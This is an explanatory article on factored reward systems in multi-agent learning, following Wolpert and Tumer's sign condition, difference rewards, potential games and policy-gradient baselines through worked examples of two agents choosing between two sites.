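# Factored reward systems: when each agent's reward agrees with the global reward

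## Many agents, one global goal

A factored reward system gives each agent in a group its own reward, chosen so that any change an agent makes on its own raises its reward exactly when the change raises a global reward for the whole group. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer introduced the idea at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s, while working on how to design large collections of learning programs. It draws on game theory and on reinforcement learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from rewards. It is unrelated to factored cognition, a proposal to break a hard reasoning task into small pieces for separate workers.

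### Agents and their rewards

In this literature, an agent is any part of a system that chooses among options and tries to increase some number. A router choosing where to send the next packet is an agent, and so is a rover choosing which rock to visit. The joint action is the list of every agent's choices. An agent's context is everything it does not set when it acts, above all the other agents' choices.

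Each joint action has a global reward, G, which measures how well the whole system did, and a reward g_i for each agent i, which that agent tries to increase. Older papers use the terms "world utility" for G and "private utility" for g_i. Both rewards can depend on what every agent does, so an agent's reward can change even when its own action stays the same.

Many practical systems have several agents and one global reward, G. Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, suggest total traffic delivered as the G of a communication network, and the quality of the scientific data as the G of a team of planetary rovers. In cases like these, the task determines G. Otherwise, a designer can build G from the agents' own rewards, for instance by adding them up or by taking the reward of the worst-off agent. These two choices lead to different behaviour.

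The agents learn by trial and error. In the simplest scheme, each agent tracks the average reward it has received after choosing each option. It usually chooses the option with the highest average, but occasionally tries another to keep the averages up to date. It needs no model of the other agents, whose choices affect its learning only by changing its reward.

Putting a single learner in charge of all the agents would avoid having to assign separate rewards, but this is often impractical, as Wolpert and Tumer explained in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). Sometimes the agents cannot all communicate with a centre, the centre lacks the computing power, or nobody knows what program it should run. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Fifty agents with two options each have more than a quadrillion joint actions, too many to try. Fifty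 separate learners would each have a much smaller search, but somebody would have to decide what to reward each one for.

The design problem is to choose the agents' rewards g_i, given the global reward G. Each agent then pursues its own g_i as well as it can. The designer never picks an action directly, so she can influence G only through the rewards. Wolpert and Tumer describe this task as inverse game theory. Game theorists usually start from the players' rewards and work out how the players will behave, whereas the designer starts from the result she wants and looks for rewards that produce it.

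### Two agents and two sites

A small example shows how a reasonable-looking choice of rewards can go wrong. Two agents each choose site A or site B without knowing what the other will do. Site A produces 10 with one agent and 12 with two, while site B produces 5 with one and 6 with two. A second agent therefore adds only 2 at A and 1 at B. The global reward G is the total output of both sites.

Suppose the designer gives an agent all of a site's output if it is alone there, and half if it shares the site with one other agent.

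| Agent 1's site | Agent 2's site | G | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| A | B | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| B | A | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| B | B | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The best arrangement is one agent at each site, which gives a G of 15, but the equal split does not lead the agents to it. If agent 2 is at A, agent 1 gets 6 at A and 5 at B. If agent 2 is at B, agent 1 gets 10 at A and 3 at B. Agent 1 gets more at A in both cases, and the same holds for agent 2, so both go to A and G is 12.

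The outcome AA (both agents at A) is the only Nash equilibrium in this example, meaning the only joint choice from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its choice alone. From AB, the agent at B can raise its reward from 5 to 6 by moving to A. From BB, either agent can raise its reward from 3 to 10 by moving to A. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't involve G, so whether an equilibrium is good for the system depends on how the designer has tied the agents' rewards to G.

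Agents that learn by trial reach the same outcome. However often agent 2 chooses each site, agent 1's average reward is between 6 and 10 at A and between 3 and 5 at B. These ranges do not overlap, so with enough trials of each site agent 1 will come to prefer A, and a better learning method would only speed this up. The agents end up with no higher G than if they had chosen their sites by tossing coins. Coin tosses would produce each row of the table a quarter of the time, for an average G that is also 12.

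If agent 1 switches to B from AA, G rises from 12 to 15. But agent 1's own reward falls from 6 to 5, while agent 2's rises from 6 to 10. Agent 1 therefore has an incentive to avoid the one change that would help the system.

The two rewards add up to G in every row, but this alone does not put the agents on the system's side. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, a paper from the same research programme, discusses this kind of alignment before turning to factored systems as the more careful idea. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the problem with rush-hour traffic. Suppose each driver's reward is how quickly that driver gets to work, and G is the sum over all drivers. Any change that makes every driver faster must then raise G. Yet a freeway with no metering lights or carpool lanes still clogs up, because each driver changes only what he or she does. The two sites have the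 same defect. A change that raises both agents' rewards always raises G, but switching from AA to one agent at each site does not raise both rewards. The result can be worse than a shortfall of 3. According to *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, a companion paper, some systems move quickly to a minimum of G even though every change that benefits all the agents also benefits the whole.

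### Where the idea came from

Engineers in the 1990s usually built large distributed systems by modelling the whole system in detail and then tuning the parts by hand until they worked together. Wolpert and Tumer thought this was laborious and fragile, and wanted the agents' own learning to do most of the tuning. They had already posed this design problem in a 1999 draft, *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*. They called such a system a COIN, short for "collective intelligence". A COIN has many processors running at once, little or no central communication or control, and a global reward, G, that rates the whole system.

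They also named failures that good rewards should prevent. One was the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking a little more for themselves. Another was Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow traffic. Their evidence at that stage came from what they called artificial domains, including simulated packet routing and versions of the El Farol bar problem, where each agent decides every night whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only when it is not too full.

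Economists already had a field for a similar problem, called mechanism design. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) describes it as a setting where agents have their own reward functions, which the designer cannot see. The designer adds payments to make the agents truthful and steer the group towards a good result. An auctioneer, for instance, can set the rules for who gets a painting and at what price, but cannot change how much a bidder wants it. Wolpert and Tumer pointed out that the builder of an artificial system has more freedom. A router has only the preferences its builder installs, so the builder doesn't need auctions or other devices to make it truthful.

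Mechanism designers often aim for Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In their later survey, Tumer and Wolpert objected that such a state need not have a high G. In the two-site example, AA is Pareto efficient under the equal split because every other row of the table leaves at least one agent with less than 6, yet its G is 3 below the best. The objection is weaker if agents can pay each other. When agent 1 moves from A to B, it loses 1 and agent 2 gains 4, so a payment of 2 from agent 2 to agent 1 would leave both better off than at AA.

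The line between designing agents' rewards and mechanism design is partly a matter of labels. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) acknowledges that the first can be seen as a subfield of the second. The practical difference is that a designer working with people has to take their preferences as fixed, while a designer working with programs may not have to take anything as fixed.

If the designer is free to choose the agents' rewards, the obvious solution is to give every agent the whole of G. Researchers had used this team reward before 1999. In the example, an agent that leaves A while the other stays now raises its own reward from 12 to 15, so the two no longer get stuck at AA. Tumer and Wolpert call this the trivial solution and object that it stops working as the number of agents grows, because each agent has to detect the effect of its own action on a number that all the others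 are changing at the same time.

Suppose there are a hundred separate copies of the two-site problem, with two hundred agents, and G is the total over all of them. When one agent switches sites, G changes by 3 or by 9, depending on where its partner is. If the agents in the other ninety-nine pairs are still choosing at random, their total output varies from round to round with a standard deviation of about 37. An agent that learns from G would need a great many rounds to find out which site is better, and its partner may well have changed its behavior by then. The team reward also requires somebody to compute G centrally and broadcast it to every agent, which is awkward in a system whose parts can barely communicate.

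Tumer and Wolpert compare giving every agent the global reward, G, to giving employees stock options. Options tie an employee's income to the firm's success, so what is good for the employee is also good for the firm. But they usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their work affects the share price. Tumer and Wolpert wanted a reward that keeps this alignment but is easier to learn from. Their main proposal was to reward each agent with G minus a term that the agent's own action cannot change.

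Researchers still study this design problem, mostly in control engineering, where it is called utility design. In *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025), a designer assigns each agent a reward that depends only on the information available to that agent. The design is judged by its price of anarchy, which is G at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the best possible G. For the equal split, this is 12/15, or 0.8. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) shows that, in the problems it covers, agents whose rewards differ from G can have better worst-case guarantees than agents that all receive G. It also argues against the common practice of making the agents' rewards add up to the system's total, as the equal split does. That constraint makes sense when people have to share a real cost, but there is little reason for it when rewards are only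 numbers in a program.

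## What it means for a reward system to be factored

With the equal split, an agent at site A could raise G by moving to site B but would lose reward by doing so. A reward system is factored when no agent ever faces such a conflict. The exact condition compares two options for a single agent while everything else stays the same.

### The sign condition

Take an agent i, a context c, and two options a and b that the agent could choose in that context. The system is factored if, for every such agent, context and pair of options,

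sgn[g_i(a, c) − g_i(b, c)] = sgn[G(a, c) − G(b, c)]

Here sgn is the sign of a number, which is +1, −1 or 0. If switching from b to a raises or lowers G, it must change the agent's reward in the same direction. If the switch leaves G unchanged, it must leave the reward unchanged. The sizes of the changes don't have to match, so a switch that raises G by 1,000 may raise the agent's reward by only 0.01.

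In a factored system, a change in an agent's action can leave its reward unchanged only if it also leaves G unchanged. Suppose a designer gives each agent in the two-site example a bonus of 1 whenever total output reaches 10, and nothing otherwise. An agent whose partner is at A gets the bonus wherever it goes, because G is 12 or 15. The bonus never falls when G rises, but it gives this agent no reason to choose 15 over 12, so the system is not factored.

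The equal split meets the condition when an agent's partner is at B, because moving from A to B then lowers both G and the agent's reward. It fails when the partner is at A, and one failure is enough to make the system not factored.

The condition covers only changes that one agent makes alone. Wolpert and Tumer point out that such a change in a factored system can raise both the agent's own reward and G while lowering other agents' rewards by any amount.

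### Why a looser condition fails

Wolpert and Tumer used the term "weak triviality" for the looser alignment that the equal split and their rush-hour drivers have. A system is weakly trivial if G never falls when the agents switch to a joint action that is at least as good for every agent.

A weakly trivial system can still jam, as an example with invented numbers shows. A hundred drivers each choose whether to wait at the on-ramp for a gap or push straight in. Pushing in saves a driver 5 minutes and delays each of the other ninety-nine by 6 seconds, or 9.9 minutes in total. Every driver does better by pushing in, whatever the others do. But when they all push in, each saves 5 minutes and loses 9.9, so everybody arrives 4.9 minutes later than if they had all waited.

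If all hundred drivers went back to waiting, every one of them would gain and G would rise, as weak triviality requires. But a single driver can only change their own choice between waiting and pushing in, which helps some people and hurts others, so weak triviality does not apply. The sign condition does apply, and the drivers' rewards fail it, because pushing in raises a driver's reward by 5 and lowers G by 4.9. A fine worth 9.9 minutes would fix this, because pushing in would then lower the driver's reward by 4.9, the same amount as G.

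Weak triviality is still useful where agents can guarantee each other's rewards. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a round of trades in a computational market, where each agent's reward depends only on the goods it ends up holding. If the agents, unlike drivers, have contracts with each other that ensure every agreed trade goes through, and they accept only trades that raise their rewards, no agent's reward falls and G cannot end up lower than it started.

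### At one point or everywhere

A system can be factored in some contexts and not in others. In the two-site example, the equal split is factored at BB, because each agent has a partner at B and so the signs match for both. It is not factored at the other three joint actions, because in each at least one agent has a partner at A. Being factored at BB helps the designer little, since BB has the lowest G of the four and either agent gains by leaving it.

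The 1999 definition was also about a single point, but in a narrower sense. It covered only comparisons between what the system actually did and what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. For example, if an agent currently chose option a and could switch to b or c, the definition covered a versus b and a versus c, but not b versus c.

| Option | G | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
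| a (current) | 5 | 5 |
| b | 7 | 9 |
| c | 9 | 7 |

Both alternatives improve on a, for the agent and for G, so the 1999 condition holds at a. But the agent prefers b to c, while c is better for the system. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, therefore required the signs to match for every pair of options in the agent's context, including pairs that leave out the current one. He noted that the 1999 condition is necessary for the new one but not sufficient. If the 1999 condition holds at every joint action, though, the two definitions agree, because each option is then the current one at some joint action.

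Wolpert stated the new definition in terms of what he called intelligence, a score for how well an agent has chosen given its context. In the usual version, it is the share of the agent's options that would have given it no more reward than the one it chose. An agent with ten options whose choice is at least as good as six of them (counting itself) has an intelligence of 0.6. Replacing the agent's reward with G gives a second score, and the system is factored in a context if the two scores are equal for every option there. At AA, under the equal split, agent 1 has chosen the better of its two options by its own reward but the worse one by G, so its scores are 1 and 1/2.

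Wolpert proved that comparing scores is equivalent to comparing signs. The score depends only on how a reward ranks the options, so the two scores match throughout a context exactly when the two rankings match. Tumer and Agogino (2002) had already defined factored systems by equal scores in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, requiring equality for all joint actions. "Factored" without a qualifier has this stronger meaning, factored everywhere.

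In a factored system, an agent that chooses well by its own reward also chooses well by G. But agents may still choose badly by their own rewards, for instance because they learn slowly. They may also all choose well and reach a joint action that several agents could improve together but none could improve alone. Wolpert treated these as separate problems, belonging to machine learning and to the study of search.

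### Which rewards satisfy the condition

There is a simple description of all the rewards that satisfy the sign condition. Wolpert and Tumer proved a version of it in 1999:

*A system is factored exactly when, for every agent i, g_i = f_i(c, G) for some function f_i that is strictly increasing in G in every context c.*

In a factored system, anyone who knows the context and the value of G can work out the agent's reward without knowing what the agent did. The agent's action affects its reward only by changing G. The function from G to the reward can be completely different in different contexts, but within each context a higher G must always mean a higher reward.

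One half of the proof is immediate. Suppose g_i has this form. In any fixed context, the same increasing function converts G into reward for all of the agent's options. An option with a higher G therefore gets a higher reward, and options with equal G get equal rewards, so the sign condition holds.

For the other half, suppose the sign condition holds, and again fix a context c. For each value x that G can take in this context, pick any option that produces x, and let f_i(c, x) be the reward agent i gets for it. Any choice works, because two options with the same G must give the same reward. The function is strictly increasing in x because an option with a higher G must give a higher reward. Doing this for every context and agent gives the functions in the theorem.

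The 1999 version required f_i to have a positive derivative with respect to G. This is slightly too strict, since it excludes a reward such as G cubed, which ranks every option correctly but has a derivative of zero where G is zero. Wolpert later required only that f_i be strictly increasing. Both versions apply only to joint actions that can happen. If two rovers can never occupy the same spot, the designer can assign any reward to the case where they do.

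The simplest choice of f_i is G itself, which gives the team reward. Another is G divided by the number of agents, n. A third is G minus a term that depends only on the context. In the two-site example, a natural context term is what the other agent would have produced alone, which is 10 at A and 5 at B. The table compares these rewards for agent 1 with the equal split and groups the rows by agent 2's site.

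| Agent 2's site | Agent 1's site | G (team reward) | Equal split of each site | G/2 | G minus agent 2's output alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| A | B | 15 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| B | A | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| B | B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The equal split and G/2 both divide the whole output between the agents, and they give the same rewards at AA and BB. They differ only when the agents are at different sites, because the equal split divides each site's output separately and G/2 divides the total. Dividing the sites separately makes the equal split violate the sign condition, which G/2 satisfies.

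In the last column, agent 1's reward is 5 in one row and 10 in another, although G is 15 in both. This is consistent with the theorem because the rows belong to different contexts, and agent 1 cannot move between them by changing its own action. Within each context, a change in agent 1's action changes its reward and G by the same amount, either 3 or 9. Wolpert uses "difference utility" for a slightly broader class, in which the designer may also multiply the result by any positive number that depends only on the context.

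The designer can choose any context term, even one that lowers an agent's reward when another agent's move raises G. Suppose each agent gets G plus a bonus of 10 whenever the *other* agent is at B. An agent cannot affect its own bonus, so the system is factored. If agent 1 moves from B to A while agent 2 stays at B, G rises from 6 to 15 and agent 1's reward rises from 16 to 25. But agent 2 loses its bonus, so its reward falls from 16 to 15.

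The same rewards show that a factored system need not be weakly trivial. If the agents move together from AA to BB, each agent's reward rises from 12 to 16 while G falls from 12 to 6. The equal split is weakly trivial but not factored, so neither property implies the other.

The theorem also makes it easy to show that a reward is not factored. In the two-site example, a reward that depends only on the agent's own site cannot be factored. The agent's better site for G is B when its partner is at A, and A when its partner is at B, but such a reward ranks the two sites the same way in both cases.

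### The link to potential games

A closely related concept in game theory is the potential game, in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to change its action alone. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1996. *Potential Games*, MIT lecture slides by Yildiz (2024), gives the standard definition of an ordinal potential as a function P such that a change of action by one player raises that player's payoff exactly when it raises P.

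This is the sign condition with P in place of G. The definition covers only increases, but reversing a change turns an increase into a decrease, so decreases must match too. A change that leaves one of the two quantities unchanged must then leave the other unchanged. So a system is factored exactly when G is an ordinal potential for the agents' rewards.

When an agent changes its action, an exact potential must change by the same amount as that agent's reward, not just in the same direction. G is an exact potential if and only if every agent's reward is G minus a context term, which may be zero. The context term cancels when an agent compares two of its own options, so the agent's reward changes by exactly as much as G. Conversely, if every change by agent i moves g_i and G by the same amount, then G − g_i doesn't depend on agent i's action, so it is a context term. If each agent receives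 G/n, its reward changes by a fixed fraction of the change in G, and game theorists call G a weighted potential.

Being a potential game isn't enough to make a system factored, because G itself has to be a potential, and the game's potential may be some other function. Under the equal split, for example, an agent that moves from A to B loses 1 if its partner is at A and 7 if its partner is at B. A function P that is 8 at AA, 7 at AB and BA, and 0 at BB falls by the same amounts, so the equal split gives an exact potential game. But P is highest at AA, where G is only 12. Yildiz remarks that potential games can contain a considerable amount of conflict, and lists the Prisoner's Dilemma among his examples. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, yet both do worse if they both betray than if neither does.

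Early papers by Wolpert and Tumer use "exact potential game" to mean a system with the team reward, a much narrower meaning than the standard one. By the standard definition, a system that gives each agent G minus a context term is also an exact potential game, and so is the equal split.

### Degrees of factoredness

The sign condition either holds or fails, so it cannot distinguish a system with one minor conflict from a system with many conflicts. Wolpert suggested several ways to measure the degree of factoredness, including the probability that a random move within a context changes the agent's reward and G in the same direction. *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (Agogino and Tumer, 2005) uses a version of this measure, the fraction of agent i's alternatives at a given state of the system for which g_i and G change in the same direction.

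Under the equal split, each agent has two comparisons, one for each site its partner might be at. The agent's reward and G change in the same direction in one of them, so the degree of factoredness is 1/2, the value we would expect from a reward unrelated to G.

That figure gives the two contexts equal weight. If an agent's partner is at A nine times out of ten, the degree is only 1/10. At AA, where the agents end up, it is 0 for both. A degree averaged over all contexts can therefore be much higher than the degree in the contexts agents meet after learning.

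Agogino and Tumer noted this problem when they measured the degree in a simulation of thirty rovers. They sampled states that the rovers reached through random actions, and acknowledged that states recorded during learning might give a different result. Their preliminary analysis found little difference for the rovers, but the two-site example shows that this need not be true elsewhere. They also mapped the degree across different kinds of state. One reward they tried scored each rover's observations as if no other rovers existed. In some regions of the map, this reward agreed with G less often than it would by chance, and they called it "anti-factored" there.

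Such maps are quick to make because they don't require training the agents first. In *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, Agogino and Tumer (2008) report that, for their harder rover problem, selecting good rewards this way was about a hundred times faster than running full simulations.

A system's result depends heavily on the formula used. Another formula Wolpert suggested is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's two intelligence scores. With all four joint actions equally likely, the equal split gets 7/8. He also suggested averaging the score for G minus the score for the agent's own reward, where 0 indicates a factored system and negative values a partly factored one. The equal split gets 0 even though it is wrong in half its comparisons, because agent 1's gap of −1/2 at AA cancels its gap of +1/2 when it moves to B.

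Ties are also a problem. Agogino and Tumer multiply the change in g_i by the change in G and count the comparison as agreement only if the product is greater than zero. They say the team reward has a degree of 1, but if two options have the same G, the product is zero and the comparison lowers the degree below 1. Counting zeros as agreement would be worse, since a reward that never changes would then get a degree of 1. Counting a comparison as agreement when the two changes are both positive, both negative or both zero, as in the original condition, avoids both problems.

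Later researchers have adopted the graded measure. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes high factoredness as ensuring that what each agent learns separately benefits the whole system, but only full factoredness can ensure this. Suppose an agent has 100 options, and its reward ranks 99 of them as G does but puts the worst option for G at the top. Of the 4,950 pairs of options, only the 99 that include this one are in the wrong order, so the degree of factoredness is 0.98. An agent that learns to maximise this reward will still choose the worst option for the system.

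## Why factored rewards give each agent a correct learning signal

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out which of its options bring it more reward. In a factored system, those options also raise the global reward G, as long as everything the agent does not control stays the same. Wolpert and Tumer based their case for factored rewards on this fact. The case is strong for one agent in one context, but it weakens when several agents change together or when an agent has to average over contexts.

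### Scoring a choice

The argument starts from intelligence, the score that Wolpert used to restate the sign condition. For an agent i that takes option a in context c, the intelligence with respect to any reward U is

N_i,U(a, c) = the share of agent i's options b for which U(b, c) ≤ U(a, c)

If some options matter more than others, the designer can weight them. She can also leave out options the agent never considers, and a score of 1 then means the agent made the best choice among those it does consider.

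The score measures only how good the choice is, so a crude program that makes a lucky choice gets the same score as a sophisticated one that works out the same choice. The score also doesn't depend on the reward's units, so scores for g_i and G are comparable even when one reward is in dollars and the other in packets.

In a factored system, every option has the same score by the agent's own reward as by the global reward, G. Suppose an engineer can install one of two programs on a router. In the current traffic, the first would pick an option that scores 0.9 by the router's own reward, and the second would pick one that scores 0.6. The first option gives the router more reward, so it also gives a higher G. The engineer can therefore compare the programs by looking only at the router's reward. Wolpert and Tumer conclude that, given the rest of the system, the smarter learner also produces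 the better G.

If the other routers respond to the new program by changing their own routes, the two programs no longer face the same context, so we can't use their scores to tell which gives the higher G. The scores also don't measure how much G improves. A program that scores 0.9 instead of 0.6 might raise G by a thousand or by a thousandth.

### Equilibria and the way to them

At a Nash equilibrium, every agent has an intelligence of 1 by its own reward. In a factored system, every agent then also has an intelligence of 1 by G, so no agent can raise G by changing only its own choice. Conversely, any joint action where no agent can raise G in this way is a Nash equilibrium.

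If a factored system has a finite number of joint actions, the one with the highest G is always an equilibrium, so the system has at least one. No agent can increase its own reward by leaving that joint action. Under the equal split, however, an agent at site B gains by leaving the best joint action to join its partner at A.

Not every game has an equilibrium of this kind. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the losing player can always gain by turning their coin over. No choice of G could make this game factored, because G would have to rise each time the losing player did this, yet return to its starting value after four turns, when both coins are back in their original positions.

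If agents in a finite factored system change their actions one at a time, and only when the change raises their own reward, they must eventually reach an equilibrium. Each change also raises G, so the system can never return to an earlier joint action, and there are only finitely many joint actions.

Learning agents spend much of their time away from equilibrium, because they explore and make mistakes. According to Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, game theorists and mechanism designers had rarely considered incentives away from equilibrium. Factored rewards give agents the right incentives there too. Suppose an agent has ten options, and its reward ranks the best option for G first but the other nine in the reverse of G's order. A perfect learner still picks the best option. A learner that picks its second choice has an intelligence of 0.9 by its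 own reward but only 0.1 by G, because that option is the worst for the system. With a factored reward, both scores would be 0.9.

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, write that a factored system cannot have a tragedy of the commons. This is right in the sense that no agent can increase its own reward with a change that lowers G. But they support the claim by saying that optimal global behaviour corresponds to the agents being at a Nash equilibrium. The best joint action is a Nash equilibrium, but there can be others with lower G.

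### The central equation

Wolpert combined these steps in what he called the central equation. Let s be everything that the designer sets, including the agents' rewards. Let N_g be the list of all the agents' intelligences by their own rewards, and N_G the list of their intelligences by G. The designer cannot predict exactly what the agents will do, so she has only probabilities for these lists and for G. Averaging over N_G, and then over N_g, gives

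P(G | s) = ∫ P(G | N_G, s) [ ∫ P(N_G | N_g, s) P(N_g | s) dN_g ] dN_G

The rightmost term in the equation, P(N_g | s), describes how well the agents choose, judged by their own rewards. We can call it the learning term. The alignment term, P(N_G | N_g, s), describes how good those choices are when judged by G. The search term, P(G | N_G, s), describes how high G is, given how well each agent has chosen as judged by G. Wolpert linked the three terms to machine learning, economics and search, respectively.

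Factoredness fixes the alignment term. The two lists are then always identical, so the equation reduces to

P(G | s) = ∫ P(G | N, s) P(N | s) dN

where N is the shared list. The learning and search terms can still be poor. With a team reward in a large system, for example, the learning term is usually poor because each agent's effect on G is lost among everyone else's.

The equation follows from the rules of probability and holds for any system, so it cannot show that a particular design will work, but it helps separate the ways a design can fail. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari compared rewards on bin packing, which means fitting items into as few bins as possible without overfilling any. Each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item, and all the methods used a smoothed version of the bin count during the search. After 200 steps,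 agents with a team reward used an average of 7.84 bins, while agents with a difference reward (G minus a term that the agent's own action cannot change) used 3.52. Both rewards are factored, so the gap probably comes from the learning term.

The evidence for the search term is weaker. Simulated annealing, a standard search method that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement but less often as the run goes on, averaged 6.00 bins on its own. Adding an annealing step to the difference-reward agents lowered their average from 3.52 to 3.32, but the error ranges overlap. Adding it to the team-reward agents left their average at 7.84.

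### A poor equilibrium can be stable

Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and G is 10 at AA, 8 at BB and 0 if they choose differently. If one agent switches from B to A while the other stays at B, G falls from 8 to 0, so under any factored reward the switching agent's own reward also falls. At BB, both agents therefore have an intelligence of 1, by their own rewards and by G, even though G is 2 below its maximum.

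A different factored reward would not help. The sign condition determines which way an agent's reward moves in every comparison, so all factored rewards for the same G have the same equilibria. These equilibria can be arbitrarily poor. For example, BB would still be stable if its G were 0.01.

Where the agents end up depends on how they start. If agent 2 chooses A with probability p, the average G is 10p when agent 1 chooses A and 8(1 − p) when it chooses B, so A is better only if p is above 4/9. Two agents with a team reward that start by choosing A or B with equal probability will tend towards AA, but two that have mostly been choosing B will keep choosing it.

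This is a failure of the search term, and the usual remedy is exploration. In the annealing program that Wolpert and colleagues used, each agent began with a 75% chance of keeping its current option at each step, and all agents drew their options at the same time. Two agents at BB would both try A in one step out of 16. Ten agents that all had to move together would do so about once in a million steps.

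### Agents that change at the same time

In the two-site example, when both agents are at A, each can work out that moving to B would raise G by 3. If both move, G falls from 12 to 6. Each then sees that moving back to A would raise G by 9, and if both do so, they return to AA. They could alternate forever, with an average G of 9, which is worse than the average of 12 they would get by choosing sites by coin toss. Each agent is right about the effect of its own move, but the sign condition compares an agent's options with the other agent held still, and here both agents move at once.

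Wolpert and Tumer describe a similar case with two routers that each have one packet to send. They can use a shared link, whose total cost is x³ when x packets use it, or their own private links, which cost 2 per packet. A router sending alone would do best on the shared link, at a cost of 1. If both use the shared link, the total cost is 8, compared with 4 if both use their private links. Each router minimizes its own cost, but a team reward would not remove the problem. When both are on their private links, either can lower the total from 4 to 3 by switching alone, but if both switch, the total rises to 8.

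Smaller steps make the problem much less severe. Suppose each agent at AA moves to B with probability q instead of moving for certain. The average G is then

12 + 6q − 12q²

The 6q comes from the two gains of 3, and the 12q² is the loss from rounds in which both agents move. For small q the gains are much larger than the loss, and G improves for any q between 0 and 1/2. The agents' individual incentives are therefore a good guide to small simultaneous changes but can be misleading for large ones.

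Some formal guarantees avoid the issue by assuming that only one agent changes at a time. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train pairs of language models with a form of difference reward. They prove a lower bound on the improvement from each update, but only if the update is small and the other model stays fixed. They call the result a sanity check and say it does not guarantee that their practical training method converges.

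### Averaging over contexts

An agent that keeps one average reward for each option mixes rewards from different contexts. The sign condition applies within each context, so it does not ensure that the averages rank the options correctly.

Suppose agent 2 chooses A or B with equal chance, and agent 1 must choose without knowing which. Agent 1's reward is G, multiplied by 10 whenever agent 2 chooses A. The multiplier is positive and agent 1 cannot change it, so the system is still factored if agent 2 receives G itself.

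| Agent 1's site | G if agent 2 is at A | G if agent 2 is at B | Average G | Agent 1's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | 13.5 | 67.5 |
| B | 15 | 6 | 10.5 | 78 |

Agent 1 should go to A, where average G is 3 higher, but its average reward is higher at B. Choosing B raises G by 3 when agent 2 is at A and lowers it by 9 when agent 2 is at B. The multiplier turns the gain of 3 into 30 and leaves the loss of 9 unchanged. More experience will not help agent 1, because its averages are accurate for a reward that gives ten times as much weight to the case where agent 2 is at A.

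Mean intelligence cannot be used to detect the problem, because it is the same whether agent 1 always chooses A or always chooses B, although the average values of G for these two policies differ by 3. If agent 1 always chooses A, its intelligence is 1/2 when agent 2 is at A and 1 when agent 2 is at B, so the mean is 3/4. If it always chooses B, the two scores swap and the mean is again 3/4.

If agent 1 could see agent 2's site before choosing, it could keep a separate average for each of agent 2's sites and would choose correctly in both cases. Without that information, even a factored reward with no multiplier can lead it to the wrong choice. Suppose agent 1's reward is G cubed and agent 2 is at A 70% of the time. Average G is 12.9 when agent 1 chooses A and 12.3 when it chooses B, but its average reward is about 2,222 for A and 2,427 for B, so it would learn to prefer B even though A gives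 a higher average G.

Subtracting a context term avoids this problem. If the reward is G(a, c) − D(c), its average for option a is

E[G(a, c)] − E[D(c)]

The second part is the same for every option, so it cancels when the agent compares two of them, and the gap in average reward equals the gap in average G. If we subtract what agent 2 would have produced alone, agent 1's rewards are 2 and 10 at A, and 5 and 1 at B. The averages are 6 and 3, which differ by 3, as do the averages of G. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number would not change which option has the higher average. But Wolpert's broader class of difference utilities allows the multiplier to vary with the context, and agent 1's misleading reward belongs to that class.

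The subtraction works only if the agent's choice does not affect which contexts occur. Suppose agent 2 waits to see where agent 1 goes and then takes the other site. G is 15 whichever site agent 1 chooses, but agent 1 gets 15 − 5 = 10 at A and 15 − 10 = 5 at B, because its choice determines where agent 2 goes, which changes the subtracted term.

### Why subtraction leaves the policy gradient unchanged

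Many learning programs adjust the parameters of a policy in small steps instead of keeping an average for each option. The policy gives the probability of each option in each state of the world. The policy gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the average reward fastest.

Write x for the state, a_i for agent i's action, a_−i for everyone else's actions, and π_i(a_i | x) for agent i's policy, with parameters θ_i. For a task that lasts one round, with states that do not depend on θ_i, the gradient of the average G with respect to θ_i is

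E[ G · ∇ log π_i(a_i | x) ]

In practice, the agent estimates this average from rounds it has played. When a round gives a high reward, the update makes that round's action more likely.

Now replace G with G − D(x, a_−i), where D does not depend on agent i's own action. This subtracts E[ D · ∇ log π_i(a_i | x) ] from the gradient. If the agents act independently given the state, the probability of a joint action is π_i(a_i | x) times the probability of the others' actions, and the subtracted amount equals

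Σ_x P(x) Σ_{a_−i} P(a_−i | x) D(x, a_−i) Σ_{a_i} π_i(a_i | x) ∇ log π_i(a_i | x)

D is outside the last sum because it does not depend on a_i. Inside that sum, π_i ∇ log π_i equals ∇π_i, so the sum is the gradient of Σ π_i(a_i | x). These probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient is zero. The whole expression is therefore zero, and the expected update stays the same.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to connect difference rewards with baselines, the terms that programmers commonly subtract from a reward to make gradient estimates less noisy. The argument fails if D depends on the agent's own action, because D then cannot move outside the sum over that action and the result need not be zero, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains.

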